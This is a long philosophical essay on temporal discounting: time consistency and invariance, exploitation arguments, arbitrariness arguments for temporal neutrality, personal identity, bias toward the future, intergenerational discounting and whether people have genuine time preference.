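Groups can be inconsistent even if none of their members is. Suppose two people discount exponentially, with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 a year, and decide about a shared budget by averaging their weights. Next year gets a weight of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and the year after gets (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The group therefore discounts by 30 per cent for the first year of delay but only about 24 per cent for the second. If it recalculates these weights every year, it will reverse some of its decisions. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* points out that such a group can be time consistent if it gives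 up invariance, for example by keeping the weights it first gave to each calendar year.

### Discounting that changes with age

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out the general rule behind this solution. They let an agent use a different discount function at every age. Let w(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t, counting both ages and dates from 1. The agent's best plans stay the best in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

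w(k, t) = α(k) × w(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't affect any choice. So the agent may start with any weights, but it has to keep their ratios the same over time. Exponential discounting follows only if we also assume that the weights depend on the delay alone.

Suppose an agent always gives date t a weight of 1/t². At age 1, it gives the next step a quarter of the weight of the current one, at age 10 about 83 per cent, and at age 100 about 98 per cent. It becomes more far-sighted as it ages but never has to abandon a plan. An agent that cares equally about every date up to some fixed date, and not at all about later ones, is also consistent.

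An agent that always cares equally about the current step and the next one, and about nothing later, has inconsistent preferences over time and can do very badly. Suppose it can stop or continue at each step. Stopping gives a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, while continuing gives nothing. The reward for stopping is always larger at the next step, so the agent always continues, intending to stop one step later, and never gets a reward. The button example in the previous section had no best plan, but this agent has a best plan at every step and never carries it out. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 values the first four stopping points at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it plans to stop at the third step and follows that plan.

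Lattimore and Hutter also show that small inconsistencies do limited harm. They measure the distance between two successive discount functions by adding up the differences in the weights they give to the remaining dates. Judged by its preferences at the first step, the agent can lose no more than the sum of these distances. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function therefore can't lead to disaster. It would be strange to treat exponential discounting as the boundary between rational and irrational agents when an agent that departs from it slightly can lose only a little.

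### Buying back the same money

People usually argue that Ada's reversal is irrational because others could profit from it. Suppose she discounts hyperbolically, as before, and has a right to $70 on day 7.

1. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange this for $80 on day 8, for a fee of 10 cents. The exchange is worth 8.89 − 8.75, or about 14 cents, to her, so she accepts.
2. On day 7, the trader offers her $70 at once for tomorrow's $80, for a fee of $20. She values the $80 at 40 and the $70 less the fee at 50, so she accepts.
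3. She ends up with $50 on day 7 and has also lost 10 cents. If she had refused both offers she would have had $70 on day 7, which she would have preferred both on day 0 and on day 7.
4. Preferences that expose a person to a sure loss, by the person's own standards, are irrational.
5. Anyone who doesn't discount exponentially is open to some loss of this kind, so only exponential discounting is rational.

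Consistency over time implies exponential discounting only if we also assume invariance, meaning that the agent gives each delay the same weight at every age. An agent whose weights change with age in the way Lattimore and Hutter describe never changes its mind, even though it doesn't discount exponentially.

The argument also assumes that Ada doesn't look ahead. If she knows on day 0 that she will accept the second offer, she knows that accepting the first will get her $50 on day 7. That is worth 50/8 = $6.25, less 10 cents, while refusing is worth $8.75. So she refuses the first offer, without changing how she discounts.

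Callender adds that the trader would have to know when Ada will change her mind and at what price. Few people meet such a trader, and it may be rational to assume that one won't. This reply is weak by itself, because the trader may only reveal an existing fault, as with circular preferences. But Ada's preferences aren't circular on either day 0 or day 7. The trader profits because her preferences differ between the two days. If a couple share a bank account and want different things, a trader could profit in the same way by dealing with each of them in turn, and we wouldn't conclude that either of them was irrational.

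### A family of selves

Strotz made much the same comparison when he wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He imagined brothers who inherit an estate. The eldest decides how to share out each year's income, favouring some brothers over others. Each year the eldest dies, and the next brother takes over with his own favourites. The family's plans therefore keep changing even though no brother changes his mind. The eldest can set up a trust that his successors can't revoke, or be especially generous to his favourites while he is in charge.

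Critics of the comparison reply that a person's selves could reach an agreement. The Ada of day 0 and the Ada of day 7 would both be better off with no trades than with two, so if she could easily bind all her selves to a compromise, it would be foolish not to. This gives her a reason to make an agreement, but it doesn't show that her earlier preferences were irrational, any more than a contract shows that the parties were irrational to want different things.

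People do sometimes bind themselves in advance. Strotz had his university pay his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. He thought people don't do this more often because they are uncertain about what they will want and what they will be able to do. On day 0, Ada would pay about 14 cents to commit herself to getting the $80, but on day 7 she would pay up to $30 to get out of that commitment.

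When people can't commit themselves, Strotz advises them to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game between an agent's successive selves. In one example, the agent can take 4 now and nothing later, or take 1 now and let its next self choose between 3 and then nothing, or 1 and then 3. The first self gives the three dates weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking 4 at 8, the stream 1, 3, 0 at 5, and the stream 1, 1, 3 at 9, the highest of the three. But the second self gives the remaining dates weights of 3 and 1, so it values 3 and then nothing at 9 and 1 and then 3 at only 6, and will choose the former. The first self should therefore take the 4, because it prefers that to the stream 1, 3, 0 it would otherwise get.

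Looking ahead does not always determine what an agent should do. The earlier agent, which cares only about the current step and the next one, does best to continue now if it expects to stop at the next step, and to stop now if it expects to continue. It could therefore plan to stop at every odd step or at every even step, and it would never have a reason to abandon either plan.

Rizzo and Whitman doubt that people always have a settled preference to be consistent with. People want both to indulge themselves and to hold back, and someone who drops a diet may still be working out a balance. They may also have learned that the diet is harder than they expected. Rizzo and Whitman accept that someone who repeatedly makes and breaks the same plan may be failing to learn. That seems a fairer criticism than saying the person's discount function has the wrong shape.

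### Callender's two papers

Callender thinks the exponential standard has a better defence than most economists give it. His earlier paper sets out this defence, then rejects it. The argument has two premises, consistency and invariance. The threat of exploitation supports consistency, and the idea that no date matters in itself supports invariance. Together the premises imply stationarity, which leads to exponential discounting given some ordinary assumptions about utility.

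He argues against requiring consistency on the grounds that people change. If someone bought a bright orange car and explained that they had wanted one ten years ago, we would find this odd, not especially rational. A defender of consistency could say that our ultimate preferences stay the same. Someone who switches from coffee ice cream to chocolate still prefers whichever flavour they enjoy more. But we can always describe an ultimate preference that hasn't changed, so no observation could show that anyone had violated the requirement.

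He argues against invariance on the grounds that time never passes without other things changing. We age, and we know roughly how long people live. When he was young, he drove a car so unreliable that he never filled the tank. To find a preference about time alone, we would have to imagine people who don't age or expect to die, and it is unclear why their preferences should guide ours. He concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational, particularly for people who face many dangers.

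A defender could put these dangers into Ada's beliefs and the effects of ageing into her utility function, then apply the standard to whatever discounting remains. Callender replies that experimenters can't control for everything that changes with time, so they can't tell whether people meet this standard. That is a strong objection to calling actual people irrational because of their answers in experiments, but it leaves open whether the standard is correct. Callender himself accepts the standard in some cases, such as setting an alarm for the morning, when very little will change in eight hours. Greene accepts only a conditional version of Callender's conclusion, that if any discounting is permissible, non-exponential discounting is too.

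Callender (2023) derives exponential discounting differently in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*. In a preprint of the paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, he distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. The first is that it shouldn't matter whether something is past, present or future. Moving the present from day 0 to day 7 then shouldn't change Ada's ranking, which is consistency. The second is that calendar dates shouldn't matter, which is invariance.

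The logical structure is the same as before, but neutrality now supports consistency in place of exploitation. Callender doesn't withdraw his earlier criticisms, and he raises the problem of changing preferences again. He is more willing to grant invariance, by writing any dates that matter into the utility function, as Strotz did with the birthday champagne. He thinks people are really worried about the changes of mind that remain, which come only from the passing of time.

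The derivation requires discounting to be exponential but doesn't set the rate. Callender suspects that a moderate Humean can require exponential discounting but nothing stricter, such as a rate of zero. But both of his premises already restrict what people may care about, so a Humean who accepts them has conceded a good deal before considering the rate.

### Is consistency over time structural?

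A demand for consistency over time looks structural. We can see that Ada's preference has reversed even if we don't know whether it is better to wait and haven't decided which of her rankings she should give up. But unlike the would-be medical student who won't take the entrance exam, Ada doesn't have conflicting attitudes at the same time. By day 7 she no longer prefers the $80. To find fault with her, we have to say that her preferences on one day should be consistent with those she had on another.

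There is a good reason to require something like this of beliefs. If Ada changes her mind about how far away the sea is without learning anything relevant, she must be wrong on at least one of the days, because the sea hasn't moved. The same would be true of her preferences if the $80 were simply more desirable than the $70, or less, whatever day it is. But desirability may depend partly on a person's position, as when a parent has more reason than a stranger to care about a particular child. In that case she could be right on both days. To rule this out for time, we have to claim that being near the present makes nothing more desirable. That is a substantive requirement, and so is the alternative claim that she ought to defer to her earlier self.

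A narrower, structural requirement is that an agent's plans fit her beliefs about what she will do. Ada violates it if she plans on day 0 to wait for the $80 but believes she will take the $70 when the time comes. She can meet it by binding herself to wait or by planning to take the $70, and neither requires her to discount exponentially.

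## Is it irrational to care less about the future at all?

Ada can be consistent and still treat herself badly. Suppose she halves the weight of pain for each year of delay, and the pain of her dental treatment grows by two thirds for each year she puts it off. It would be 6 units now, 10 next year, 16.7 the year after and 77 in five years. At today's weights, these count as 6, 5, 4.2 and 2.4. Waiting always looks better to her, so she never goes, and because her discounting is exponential, she never changes her mind. Greene makes the same point with an example about getting up early, in which a hyperbolic discounter sets the alarm and ignores it, while an equally lazy exponential discounter never sets it.

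If Ada is making a mistake, it must be that she cares less about next year in the first place, and believers in temporal neutrality think this is a mistake. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that how he would feel in a year's time ought to be "just as important to me as my feelings next minute", if he was equally certain of both. John Rawls held in 1971 that "the mere difference of location in time" is no rational ground for caring more or less about something. Rawls also allowed for uncertainty and for changes in what we are able to enjoy, so a neutral Ada may still eat her biscuit today because she is hungry today.

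### The arbitrariness argument

The main argument for neutrality has two premises.

1. A rational agent's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another.
2. Whether something comes sooner or later is an arbitrary difference.
3. So a rational agent does not care more about something because it comes sooner.

Greene adds that this kind of arbitrariness makes people worse off. If Ada waits until next year, she suffers 10 units of pain when she could have suffered 6, and she agrees that 10 is more. She has no good reason for preferring what she herself considers a worse life.

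Premise 1 is also used to judge Garfield irrational, so the followers of Hume who defend him will reject it here too. Callender agrees with critics who think, for a different reason, that the premise is too strong. Suppose your opera ticket is good for this month or next, everything else is equal, and you feel like going this month. You have no reason for this preference, but it would be odd to call you irrational. A neutralist can reply by adding a free drink to next month's performance. If you chose this month only because you had to pick one, you will now switch. If you like the drink and still insist on this month, you are giving something up for an earlier date, which is the sort of preference the argument is about.

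Podgorski raises a complication that is harder to resolve. It can be rational to drink poison if you reasonably believe it is water. Perhaps it can also be rational to favour the near future if you reasonably but wrongly believe that nearness gives you a reason to. If so, Ada is irrational under premise 1 only if she should know that nearness gives her no such reason.

A comparison with space supports premise 2. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump because of the smell. Callender points out that nobody talks about "pure" spatial discounting, and he suspects that nearness in time also always stands in for something else. A neutralist can add that someone who cared about the miles themselves would puzzle us, and that it is hard to see why years should be different.

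Greene has one reservation about a rate of zero, which comes from what Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The button is an example. It gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, so the agent can always get more by waiting longer. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the best time to press is around step 100. Greene might therefore allow a very slight preference for the near future, but only for agents who live for ever.

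Greene also suggests why nearness seems to matter to us. Near things are usually more likely to happen, so favouring them may have evolved as a rough guide to probability. If so, the feeling gives us no extra information once we know the probabilities. This is a guess about our origins, and even if it is right, it only removes a reason for thinking that Ada is rational, without giving us a reason to think that she isn't.

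The charge that Ada prefers a life that is worse by her own standards fits someone who says "I'd be better off going this month" and still doesn't want to go. But Ada might say that what happens soon simply matters more to her, so 10 units next year are the better deal. To answer her, the neutralist has to say that nearness can't make a pain matter more, which restates premise 2. The size of her loss shows how much is at stake, but it doesn't show that she has made a mistake.

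### Preferences with more than one ground

Callender's main objection is that the argument applies to nobody. It targets pure time preference, but he had already argued, against invariance, that time never passes without other changes, such as ageing. He connects ageing with the increase of entropy, the physical tendency towards disorder, which the laws of nature may link to the direction of time. He concedes that discounting might be irrational in a world without such changes, but he does not concede that this matters to us.

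Greene replies that a preference can rest partly on nearness. Suppose Ada can have one biscuit today or an 80 per cent chance of two tomorrow, and each biscuit is worth one unit of utility. Waiting then has an expected utility of 1.6. If she also multiplies tomorrow's utility by 0.6 simply because it comes later, waiting is worth 0.96 and she takes the biscuit today. Her preference isn't pure, because she would wait if the two biscuits were certain, when waiting would be worth 1.2. But she would also wait if she stopped caring about nearness. The neutralist accepts her discount for uncertainty (0.8) and objects only to her discount for nearness (0.6).

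Greene borrows an example from Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson about someone who prefers one fish and chip shop because it is more likely to cause food poisoning. If that is a bad reason, it doesn't become a good one when the person adds that the shop is also cheap, or even if everyone who wanted food poisoning also happened to want cheap chips.

Smartt (2023), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, defends the neutralist in two further ways. The first uses Sullivan's version of premise 1, which also covers people who give a relevant consideration too much weight. On this version, someone who takes a doughnut today because they overestimate how unpleasant waiting will be has an arbitrary preference too, even though it is impure. This widens the principle but doesn't help much with nearness. This person has a false belief about waiting, and even Hume could criticise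 a preference based on a false belief.

Smartt's second point is that a preference can break a rule even if nobody can tell that it does. This is like Dreier's answer to the problem of Maurice and his holidays. We can describe Maurice's options so that his preferences come out consistent, but the description may not be true of him. Likewise, we may never be able to separate Ada's 0.6 from her 0.8, but if she does care about nearness, her preference still breaks the rule.

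These replies answer Callender's objection, as long as there is a fact about what moves Ada. There can be such a fact even if nearness never occurs alone. Every biscuit has weight, but we can still ask whether someone wants one for its weight. Greene grants Callender that experiments haven't shown that nearness itself moves people. Greene says their disagreement would be purely empirical if Callender accepted that nearness is a bad ground and denied only that anyone acts on it. Smartt admits that defeating the objection does not provide a positive argument for premise 1.

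### Whether we may criticise what people want

Callender had suggested that economists could use the arbitrariness argument to defend a constant discount rate. But on Sidgwick and Rawls's view, a steady 5 per cent is as arbitrary as a rate that falls. Greene compares Callender's suggestion to defending a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who says that taxation is theft. If the anarchist is right, the flat tax has to go as well. Callender's later derivation avoids this problem by using weaker kinds of neutrality than Sidgwick and Rawls wanted, which don't set the rate.

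Greene concludes that only two positions are stable, and neither makes exponential discounting the standard. The first is that we may never criticise what a preference is about, so any pattern of discounting is permissible, including patterns that make people change their minds. The second is that we sometimes may, in which case the right standard is not to discount at all.

The first half of this is persuasive, because criticizing Ada for changing her mind about the $70 and the $80 already relied on a substantive requirement, and someone who refuses to judge tastes can't appeal to one.

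The second half needs more support than the claim that preferences can be criticised. A critic could condemn the man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger and still see nothing wrong with wanting nice things soon. Or the critic could object only to steep discounting. Giving tomorrow a millionth of today's weight seems mad, but giving next year nine tenths seems much less so. Greene would call both discounts arbitrary, and can fairly ask how a consideration that deserves some weight in the second case becomes irrational in the first. But many of us judge risk in a similar way, and think it reasonable to take a small risk for a thrill but crazy to take a huge one.

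The best support for Greene's view is that if Ada's preference is beyond criticism, it is hard to see which other preferences aren't. She prefers what she admits is the greater pain, and all she gains is that it comes later. Podgorski reaches a similar point, finding the case against favouring the near future about as strong as the case against Garfield. Anyone who condemns Garfield but excuses Ada therefore has to explain why it matters how near a pain is, but not whether it falls on a Monday.

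### Less of me later

Parfit suggested that memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character connect me to my later self, and that these connections weaken over time. If concern for my own future depends on these connections, he argued, I can reasonably care less about a future self who shares fewer of them. Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew have defended versions of the same idea. Suppose that in thirty years Ada will keep only half of her present connections. She might now give a toothache she will have then half the weight of one today, just as she might care less about a cousin's toothache than about a sister's.

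This defence doesn't support pure time preference, because it depends on how closely a person is connected to their future self, not on how far away that future is. Podgorski describes a student who is about to go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to their old views. The student is more closely connected to their self in ten years than to their self next year, so on this defence they should care less about the nearer one. Someone whose character hardly changes has almost no reason to discount the future. Ada can use the defence only if she will be a noticeably different person by next year's dental appointment.

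It is also unclear why weaker connections should make pain matter less. We would think badly of anyone who cared less about a stranger's suffering because the stranger had different opinions. McMahan uses the case of a twenty-year-old with a fatal disease to argue that connections do matter. She will live five more years without treatment. A cure would give her about sixty years, but would erase all her memories and change her character completely. McMahan expects most of us to doubt that taking the cure would be rational.

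Podgorski suspects that most people would take the cure, and offers another explanation for why someone might refuse. The patient has projects and people she loves now, and the cure would end all that. It may be rational to give special weight to one's present aims, and a pleasant life can be one of them. She could then refuse the cure without caring any less about her later self's pleasures and pains.

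A second case separates the two explanations. Jekyll needs an hour of painful surgery. He also has to take a pill that, for one day, will give him a different personality and no memory of his past. If he has the surgery on that day, it will last two hours. If weak connections reduce the importance of pain as much as McMahan's case requires, Jekyll should choose the two-hour surgery on that day. Podgorski thinks it is clear that he should choose the one-hour surgery instead, and it is hard to disagree.

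Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls the appeal to identity the best justification of discounting, but argues that the standard version of this appeal can justify only exploitable discounting. Different connections fade at different speeds, so the overall discount rate falls with delay, as it did for the two people who shared a budget. A trader might profit from this. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks that rational agents can't be exploitable, but Ada could again avoid the trader by looking ahead.

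Dale Dorsey appeals to partiality instead. If I may favour my friends, perhaps I may also favour the future selves I am closest to. Podgorski replies that the usual grounds for favouring friends are missing. I share no more history with next week's self than with next year's, and neither has done anything for me. Dorsey could say that caring more about someone is enough to justify favouring them, but then someone who cared more about people with green eyes would also be justified in favouring them.

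### Pain that is already over

Most people make another distinction between times that looks just as arbitrary and find it almost impossible to give up. Podgorski adapts an example from Parfit. Dolores wakes up in hospital on a Tuesday. Either she had two hours of agonising surgery on Monday, and a drug has removed the memory, or she will have one hour of it on Wednesday. Most of us would hope for the surgery to be over, even though that means twice as much pain. Philosophers call this a bias toward the future. (People may differ over it more than philosophers have assumed, according to *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, another reply to Callender.)

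The arbitrariness argument seems to count against Dolores as well as Ada. Greene and Sullivan accepted this in 2015 and rejected both biases. Others think that if neutrality implies that Dolores should hope for surgery tomorrow, that is a reason to reject neutrality. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, notes an odd division between philosophers and economists. Philosophers tend to dismiss discounting the future as irrational but take discounting the past seriously. Economists often accept discounting the future but ignore discounting the past, because nobody can choose what has already happened.

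Podgorski looks for a difference between past and future that would justify Dolores and doesn't find one. We can influence only the future, but we prefer to have pleasures ahead of us even when we can't influence them. If the past is real and the future isn't, as some philosophers think, that seems to be a reason to want one's pleasures in the past. Time travel suggests that we care about whether a pain is still to come in our own experience, rather than about its date. If doctors could send a patient back to the Middle Ages for two hours of painful surgery, she would hardly choose that over one hour tomorrow, although the two hours would lie in the past. This describes the bias more accurately, but it doesn't explain why the bias should be rational.

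The past also causes trouble for exponential discounting. With a discount factor of 0.8 a day, the formula D(t) = d^t gives a pain ten days ago a weight of 1/0.8¹⁰, or about 9.3, so Ada would care about nine times as much about a toothache ten days ago as about the same toothache today, which nobody does. Economists can apply the formula only to the present and future, but then even an exponential discounter has a kind of preference reversal. Callender gives the example of someone who spends a fortune in one wild weekend. On Monday the pleasures are in the past and count for little, the bills are still to come, and the person regrets a plan that went exactly as intended.

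Tom Dougherty showed that a bias toward the future can also affect choices, if the person dislikes risk. Suppose Dolores is equally likely to have a long operation on Monday or a shorter one on Wednesday, and doesn't know which. Before Monday, a doctor offers her a nasty-tasting pill that would make Monday's operation ten minutes shorter and Wednesday's ten minutes longer. She takes it because it narrows the gap between the two possible outcomes. On Tuesday, the pain still to come is either 0 or 70 minutes. A second nasty-tasting pill would change this to 10 or 60. If she has already had Monday's operation, it would give her ten minutes of pain on Wednesday, and if she hasn't, it would make Wednesday's operation ten minutes shorter. She takes that pill too.

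| Total minutes of pain | If surgery is on Monday | If surgery is on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 120 | 60 |
| First pill only | 110 | 70 |
| Both pills | 120 | 60 |

Dolores has swallowed two nasty pills and changed nothing. If she were neutral, she would have refused the second one, since it widens the gap between the totals again. As with Ada and the trader, the loss arises because her preferences differ between two days, so we can't tell from it which day's preferences are at fault. Dolores is useful to Ada's defenders because most of us are sure that she is reasonable but can't say why. They could claim that Ada is reasonable too, even if we can't say why, though far fewer people are sure about her.

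### Other people's futures

When Ada puts off the dentist, she suffers for it herself, but a government that discounts utility imposes the later harm on other people. If it takes 5 per cent off the value of a life for each year of delay, it counts one death today as worse than 168 deaths a century from now. Critics condemn this as discrimination.

Defenders of discounting sometimes reply that their critics confuse two principles. We can write V(s, t) for the value that someone judging in year s gives to saving a life in year t.

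- The weak principle of time invariance says that V(0, 1) = V(100, 101). A judge today and a judge in a hundred years should give the same value to a life one year ahead of them.
- The strong principle says that V(0, 1) = V(0, 101). A judge today should give the same value to a life next year and a life in 101 years.

Critics who argue that our values shouldn't change just because time passes have supported only the weak principle. A government with a discount factor of 0.95 satisfies that principle, since V(0, 1) and V(100, 101) are both 0.95. But V(0, 101) is about 0.006, so it violates the strong principle. The defenders conclude that keeping the same values over time requires a constant discount rate but not a rate of zero.

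The defenders are right that the weak principle doesn't require a rate of zero, but it doesn't require a constant rate either. Someone who always discounts by 1/(1 + t) values a life one year ahead at 0.5, whatever the current year, and this satisfies the principle. To get a constant rate, we also need the later judge to confirm the earlier judge's trade-offs. The strong principle does require a rate of zero, but it is temporal neutrality applied to lives, so a critic who only asserts it hasn't given the defenders a reason to accept it.

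The critics do have an independent reason, which is that the lives belong to different people and each matters as much as any other. The weak principle would also have entitled people two hundred years ago to discount our lives at the same 5 per cent, so they could have let 28,000 people die today to save one of their own. Few of us would think they had weighed our lives correctly.

The most promising moral defence of discounting is that each generation is allowed to be partial to itself, just as parents are allowed to be partial to their own children.

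### Kin and strangers

A person's place in time doesn't affect their moral status, and this is a common objection to discounting. But Mogensen argues in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that we may still care more about some people than others. He cares more about his wife than about other people, for example, without thinking that they have a lower status or that everyone else should favour her too. Similarly, the next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and most people think we may care more about our children than about remote descendants. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

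Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen doubts this, because many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not if the one were their own child.

Parfit also objected that kinship can't justify a constant discount rate, because it adds to the concern we owe everybody and only the added part fades. Suppose a stranger counts for 1 and a child for 10, and the extra 9 halves with each generation. A grandchild then counts for 5.5, a great-grandchild for 3.25 and the next generation for about 2.1. The weight falls by 45 per cent at first, then by 41 and 35 per cent, and never drops below the stranger's 1. Mogensen accepts that the rate falls but denies that this is a problem. Later members of a society have different children to care about, so we shouldn't expect them to uphold every earlier decision.

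The weight we give to strangers also limits how much we may discount the future. In his work on climate change, the economist William Nordhaus used a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a life 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as a life today. A person could justify that by kinship only if they would favour one living relative over 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen finds excessive.

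Kinship also gives us no reason to care less about future people than present people when both are equally unrelated to us. For example, a rich country may have to choose between helping people in poor countries now and cutting emissions to benefit those who will live there later, and both groups are strangers to most of its citizens.

Mogensen's solution is to ask what the whole present generation should do together. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a third person are drowning, and the two women can save exactly two of them, but only by acting together. Neither woman has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they seem to have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones. Mogensen leaves open whether all of humanity is the kind of group that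 can have reasons. Even if it is, its reasons to care would weaken as family relatedness does, and time is only a convenient measure of that relatedness.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, accept a version of this argument and add others. One appeals to equality: if economies keep growing, later people will be richer than we are, so it may be unfair to ask us to make sacrifices for them. Providing for today's poor would have been a heavy burden for the Victorians, whereas today's billionaires could do it and remain very rich. Another argument is that there may be no later people. The economist Nicholas Stern allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which gives a life in 500 years about 61 per cent of the weight of a life now. Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that because we can affect only what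 comes after us, a fair division of the work of caring for people has to take account of who can affect whom.

They call the result a pure time preference, but use the term more broadly than critics of discounting such as Ramsey did. The argument from equality depends on wealth, and would support giving later generations more weight if they were going to be poorer. The argument from extinction depends on how likely extinction is. An official who accepted both arguments could still believe that a year's delay, in itself, makes no difference to how much anyone's suffering matters.

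### Irrational, or only unfair?

We can sort these arguments by applying them to someone whose choices affect nobody else. The complaint about discrimination no longer applies, unless we think people can wrong their own later selves. That complaint is a moral criticism, and so are the arguments about equality and the division of care. They may be good reasons for a government to choose one discount rate over another, but a person who ignored them would be unfair or selfish and could still be fully rational.

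The appeals to personal identity and kinship permit agents to care less about the future without requiring it, so they don't limit what an agent may want. A content-neutral model doesn't need them, because it already allows Ada to care less about a self or a descendant she feels distant from. They matter to people who have accepted neutrality about time as a rule and want exceptions to it.

Only the arbitrariness argument would require a discount rate of zero in a model of rational agents. It applies even to a person who lives alone, however consistent that person is. But the modeller would also need an account of which differences give people reasons, so that a parent may favour her own child, but Garfield may not favour Tuesdays and Ada may not favour this month. So far, philosophers have drawn these lines mostly by consulting their intuitions about cases, and the case of Dolores shows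 how badly those intuitions fit a general rule about time. An economist can weigh all generations equally without such an account. Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds, which give a government a reason to count later people equally without implying that Ada's half weights are irrational.

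## Do humans have genuine time preference?

The charge of arbitrariness applies only to people who care about delay itself, and Callender doubts that anyone does. Nearly everyone acts impatiently at times, but people have many other reasons for wanting things soon.

### What the claim requires

Suppose Ada gives a pleasure a year away half the weight of the same pleasure today. She has genuine time preference if she would still give the later pleasure less weight without any other reason to do so. To test this, we have to imagine that she is certain she will get the pleasure and be alive to enjoy it, will be no richer by then, will have the same tastes, and knows now exactly how good it will be.

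In a simple case these reasons multiply. Suppose the pleasure has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, being richer will reduce its value by 4 per cent, and Ada's poor foresight takes off another 20 per cent. Together these give a weight of 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.69. Her actual weight is 0.5, so delay itself would have to contribute a factor of 0.5/0.69, or about 0.72. If we have overlooked another reason for impatience, her time preference is even weaker than this factor implies.

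People may choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later because waiting can be unpleasant. Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, imagines someone who can have one cookie now or two in ten hours, but who will spend those hours unconscious in a stasis chamber. The wait will feel like a few seconds, and Greene thinks this makes the single cookie much less tempting. Children who ask for an early bedtime on Christmas Eve seem to reason in the same way. If Greene is right, some of what looks like time preference is people avoiding a wait as they would any other unpleasant experience.

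A preference can be genuine even if it evolved because it served another purpose. People probably like sweet things because sugar kept their ancestors alive, but someone who drinks sugar-free lemonade wants the sweetness for its own sake. Similarly, natural selection may have favoured impatience because other animals often stole food that was left for later. Ada could then have inherited a dislike of delay that persists even when she knows nobody will steal anything. That would be pure time preference, so the relevant evidence is how she chooses when she believes the later reward is safe.

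### Mises's shortcut

The economist Ludwig von Mises thought we could answer the question without experiments. In *Human Action* (1949), he argued that anyone who satisfies a desire shows by doing so that they prefer satisfaction now to satisfaction later. Someone without this preference, he reasoned, would keep saving for another day and never consume.

Suppose Ada has ten biscuits that will keep for ten days, and eating n biscuits in a day gives her √n units of utility. Her D(t) is 1 throughout. Eating one a day gives her 10 units in total, whereas eating all ten on a single day gives her only about 3.2. So she eats one today, because she prefers a first biscuit today to a second biscuit on some later day, even though she doesn't discount.

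Mises's argument works better if waiting always leads to a better outcome, as in the earlier example of the button. An agent who lived for ever and didn't discount the future might never find a good moment to press it. But people die and biscuits go stale, so people have reasons to act now even without time preference.

Mises claimed only that people prefer the sooner satisfaction if other things are equal. He treated ice in summer and ice in winter as different goods, so someone who would rather have ice next July than this January is no counterexample. That is reasonable for ice, but if we may reclassify the good whenever someone prefers to wait, no choice could count against the claim, just as no choice could show that Herb's preferences were circular once we split his outcomes finely enough. The claim is then true by definition and compatible with any D(t). We still have to find out whether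 Ada would care less about a pleasure next year if it were as certain, as welcome and as easy to picture as the same pleasure today.

### Promises that may fail

We have seen that a constant, known risk produces exponential weights. If a promised reward falls through at a rate λ (lambda), its chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt). In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered someone who doesn't know λ. Suppose this person thinks low risks are likelier than high ones, so that their beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the survival chance over every possible λ gives

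∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. The reasoning is the same as with the firm that might be sound or shaky. As Chris Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, puts it, a deal that is still alive after 80 months will probably last until month 100 as well.

Suppose k is 10 per cent a month. Ada then gives a reward ten months away a weight of 0.50 and one twenty months away a weight of 0.33. If she knew the risk was 10 per cent a month, the weights would be 0.37 and 0.14.

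We can estimate how much distrust this explanation needs from a finding by the psychologist George Ainslie in the early 1980s, which Said describes. Many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. If we treat a dollar as a unit of utility, the first choice requires 1/(1 + 6k) to be below 1/2, so k must be more than 1/6 a month. The second requires (1 + 3k)/(1 + 9k) to be above 1/2, so k must be less than 1/3. Values between these limits fit both choices, but they imply that people see a chance of between one half and two thirds that the money will fail to arrive within six months. Few people can distrust an experimenter that much. They may be applying a habit of caution from the rest of life, but if they stay cautious even after a credible assurance of payment, that habit is hard to distinguish from an inherited dislike of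 delay.

Sozou's theory also assumes that a delayed reward is worth its expected value. As *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out, this assumption leaves out any aversion to waiting. So the derivation proves that choices can look hyperbolic without impatience, but not that people aren't impatient.

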